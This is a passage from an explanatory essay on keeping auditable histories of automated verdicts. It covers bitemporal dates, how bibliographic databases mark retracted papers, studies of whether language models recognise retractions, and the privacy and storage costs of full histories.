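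The definitions are precise, but the builder has to supply the accepted knowledge, which a running system may not have. The log may also be incomplete. If nothing records the woman's edit, reasoning about the log won't reveal it.

Alglave and Cousot tested their software on synthetic cases without a live AI model. In one test, the full set of checks accepted all three valid actions and rejected all five invalid ones. A version that mainly checked permissions accepted four of the invalid actions. The tests show that the software follows the definitions, but they don't measure how often it would prevent mistakes in real use.

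### Two dates for every fact

A wrong verdict may still have been reasonable when the pipeline gave it. To check, a reviewer needs to know when a fact was true and when someone entered it in the database. Database engineers call records with both dates bitemporal, and the SQL standard has supported them since 2011.

| Licence status | True from | Entered in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 June 2025 | 1 June 2025 |
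| Suspended | Monday 2 March 2026 | Thursday 5 March 2026 |

Suppose a pipeline passed the firm on Wednesday 4 March. The first date shows that the verdict was wrong, because the firm was already suspended. The second shows that the pipeline couldn't have detected the suspension, because the register still listed the licence as clear. A reviewer with only the first date might blame the pipeline, and one with only the second might think the verdict was right.

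If the pipeline also passed the firm on Friday 6 March, using a copy of the register downloaded on 1 March, it missed a suspension that was already in the register. The look-up time shows that the copy was five days old. If the builder allowed copies up to a week old, the pipeline followed its rules, and the reviewer should ask whether a week is too long.

The database should also keep a record of entries that are later corrected. If a clerk enters a firm's suspension by mistake on 5 March and removes it on 20 March, the database should show that the false entry was in the register between those dates. If the clerk overwrites the entry, the firm can't show why a pipeline rejected it on 10 March.

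The dates don't settle every question of responsibility. A builder who knew that suspensions usually took three days to appear might still have been careless to release a large deposit after checking only the register.

### How databases mark retracted papers

Retracted scientific papers show how well corrections spread in practice. A journal retracts a paper when it no longer considers the findings reliable, and bibliographic databases are supposed to mark it as retracted.

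Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science. They found 49,924 items that at least one source marked as retracted, a total that *Reassessment of the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2024) repeats. For 10,512 of these items (21%), another source covered the item but didn't mark it. The mark was missing from 32% of the items in Scopus, 7% in Crossref and 4% in Web of Science.

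Some of those missing marks were probably not errors, because a retraction notice, the short announcement that a journal has retracted something, is not itself a retracted paper. Of 201 items the researchers examined by hand, 115 were retracted papers and 59 were retraction notices.

Sebo and Sebo (2025), in *Comparing the performance of Retraction Watch Database, PubMed, and Web of Science*, made a more controlled comparison by using 131 medical journals that PubMed and Web of Science both cover. Of the 878 retracted papers they found, Retraction Watch had 92.8%, PubMed 86.3% and Web of Science 83.6%. PubMed's share ranged from 52% to 97% depending on the medical field. These figures may be too high, because the total leaves out any retracted paper that all three databases missed.

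The gap between PubMed and Web of Science can be much wider. In *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article*, PubMed labelled all 150 retracted articles in the sample, while Web of Science labelled 59% of those it covered and Scopus 50%. Samples and dates differ between studies, so no single study's percentages reliably predict how many retractions a database will miss. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* also found low agreement across 11 databases and 85,392 items.

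A pipeline that checks scientific claims should combine several lists of retractions. Retraction Watch's database is free to download, so the pipeline could compare each new version with the papers its past verdicts relied on. It should also be able to restore a verdict, because a retraction mark can be removed. The university page for *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources*, a 2023 study by Schneider and colleagues, lists a dataset of items that Crossref marked as retracted in April 2023 but not in July 2024.

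Less is known about how long marks take to appear. *What time-lag for a retraction search on PubMed?* repeated a search for 2008 retraction notices every three months for 15 months, starting in February 2011. The count rose from 237 in the first search to 246 in November 2011, according to Grens in *Retraction Notices Delayed*. A few notices therefore took nearly three years to appear with the right label, but 96% were there in the first search. The study doesn't give a typical delay, and PubMed may be faster now.

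### Do AI assistants recognise retracted papers?

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes two tests from 2025. In one, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 30 quality reports on each of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the problem. In the other, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted articles about stem cells in their answers.

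A model might mention a retraction only when asked, so Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models directly about 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. He gave them each article's title and abstract. Journals had retracted all of the articles at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models ran offline, so they couldn't look anything up.

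GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the 161 retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. Even when a model was right, its explanation was usually wrong. Using all three would have helped little, because they tended to recognise the same articles. Together they recognised 36 (22%).

Thelwall also tested articles from eight journals, almost none of them retracted. Models given the full text wrongly called an article retracted in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers (0.11%). Because retractions are also rare, most flags could still be false, as with SAVE's voter checks. In a collection of 100,000 papers, 200 of them retracted, about three in four flags would be false even if the model recognised 18% of the retracted papers.

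These results don't apply to assistants that search the web, because they can find a retraction notice if they look for one. For a pipeline, looking up the paper in a retraction database is easier and more reliable than relying on what a model learned in training.

*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for AI systems that write about research:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim).

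An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, scores 0.95. This seems too high if the main conclusion depends on that paper. According to the paper describing the score, a high score isn't reassuring on its own, and the score is most informative for contested topics, where retractions are concentrated. With dependency records, the software could apply a stricter test by removing the retracted paper and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

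### What a withdrawal can't reach

Some actions can't be undone. If the homeowner has paid the deposit and the firm has spent it, changing the verdict won't bring the money back, just as correcting Moonwell's price didn't return the deposits that bots had taken. The records can still show who is owed compensation. The builder can also delay large or irreversible actions long enough for most corrections to arrive.

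A pipeline can change its own verdicts, but not copies of them in screenshots, emails or other companies' databases. It can record which systems received each verdict and notify them of a correction, but it can't make anyone act on the notice. Journals have the same problem with retracted papers. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites a study in which only 39% of retracted papers in emergency medicine had a watermark, so a reader with a downloaded copy might never learn of the retraction. iSchools' *News Feature* (2022) reports that 212 retracted papers about COVID-19 received 2,697 citations. Almost 90% of the citations didn't mention the retraction, although about 80% appeared after it.

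Keeping full histories often takes little storage. A pipeline that makes 10,000 checks a day and saves 20 kilobytes for each adds about 73 gigabytes a year. One that saves long documents could need a hundred times as much, unless it stores each version of a document once and has the verdicts refer to that copy. The checks can be fast. In Alglave and Cousot's software, the median check took 93 microseconds with a log of 304 events, although preparing the data for it took about an eighth of a second.

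Privacy is harder to protect with a full history, which contains old addresses, false suspensions and other details that no longer appear in the public register. A thief who steals the history gets all of them. Some privacy laws also let people demand the deletion of their data. One compromise is to delete the contents once the deadline for appeals has passed and keep only a fingerprint of each record. The pipeline could still find the verdicts that used a withdrawn version, but a reviewer could no longer see what that version contained.

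Even fingerprints can reveal the contents of short fields. If a licence can only be "clear" or "suspended", anyone can compute the fingerprint of each word and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each field before computing its fingerprint and storing those values separately.
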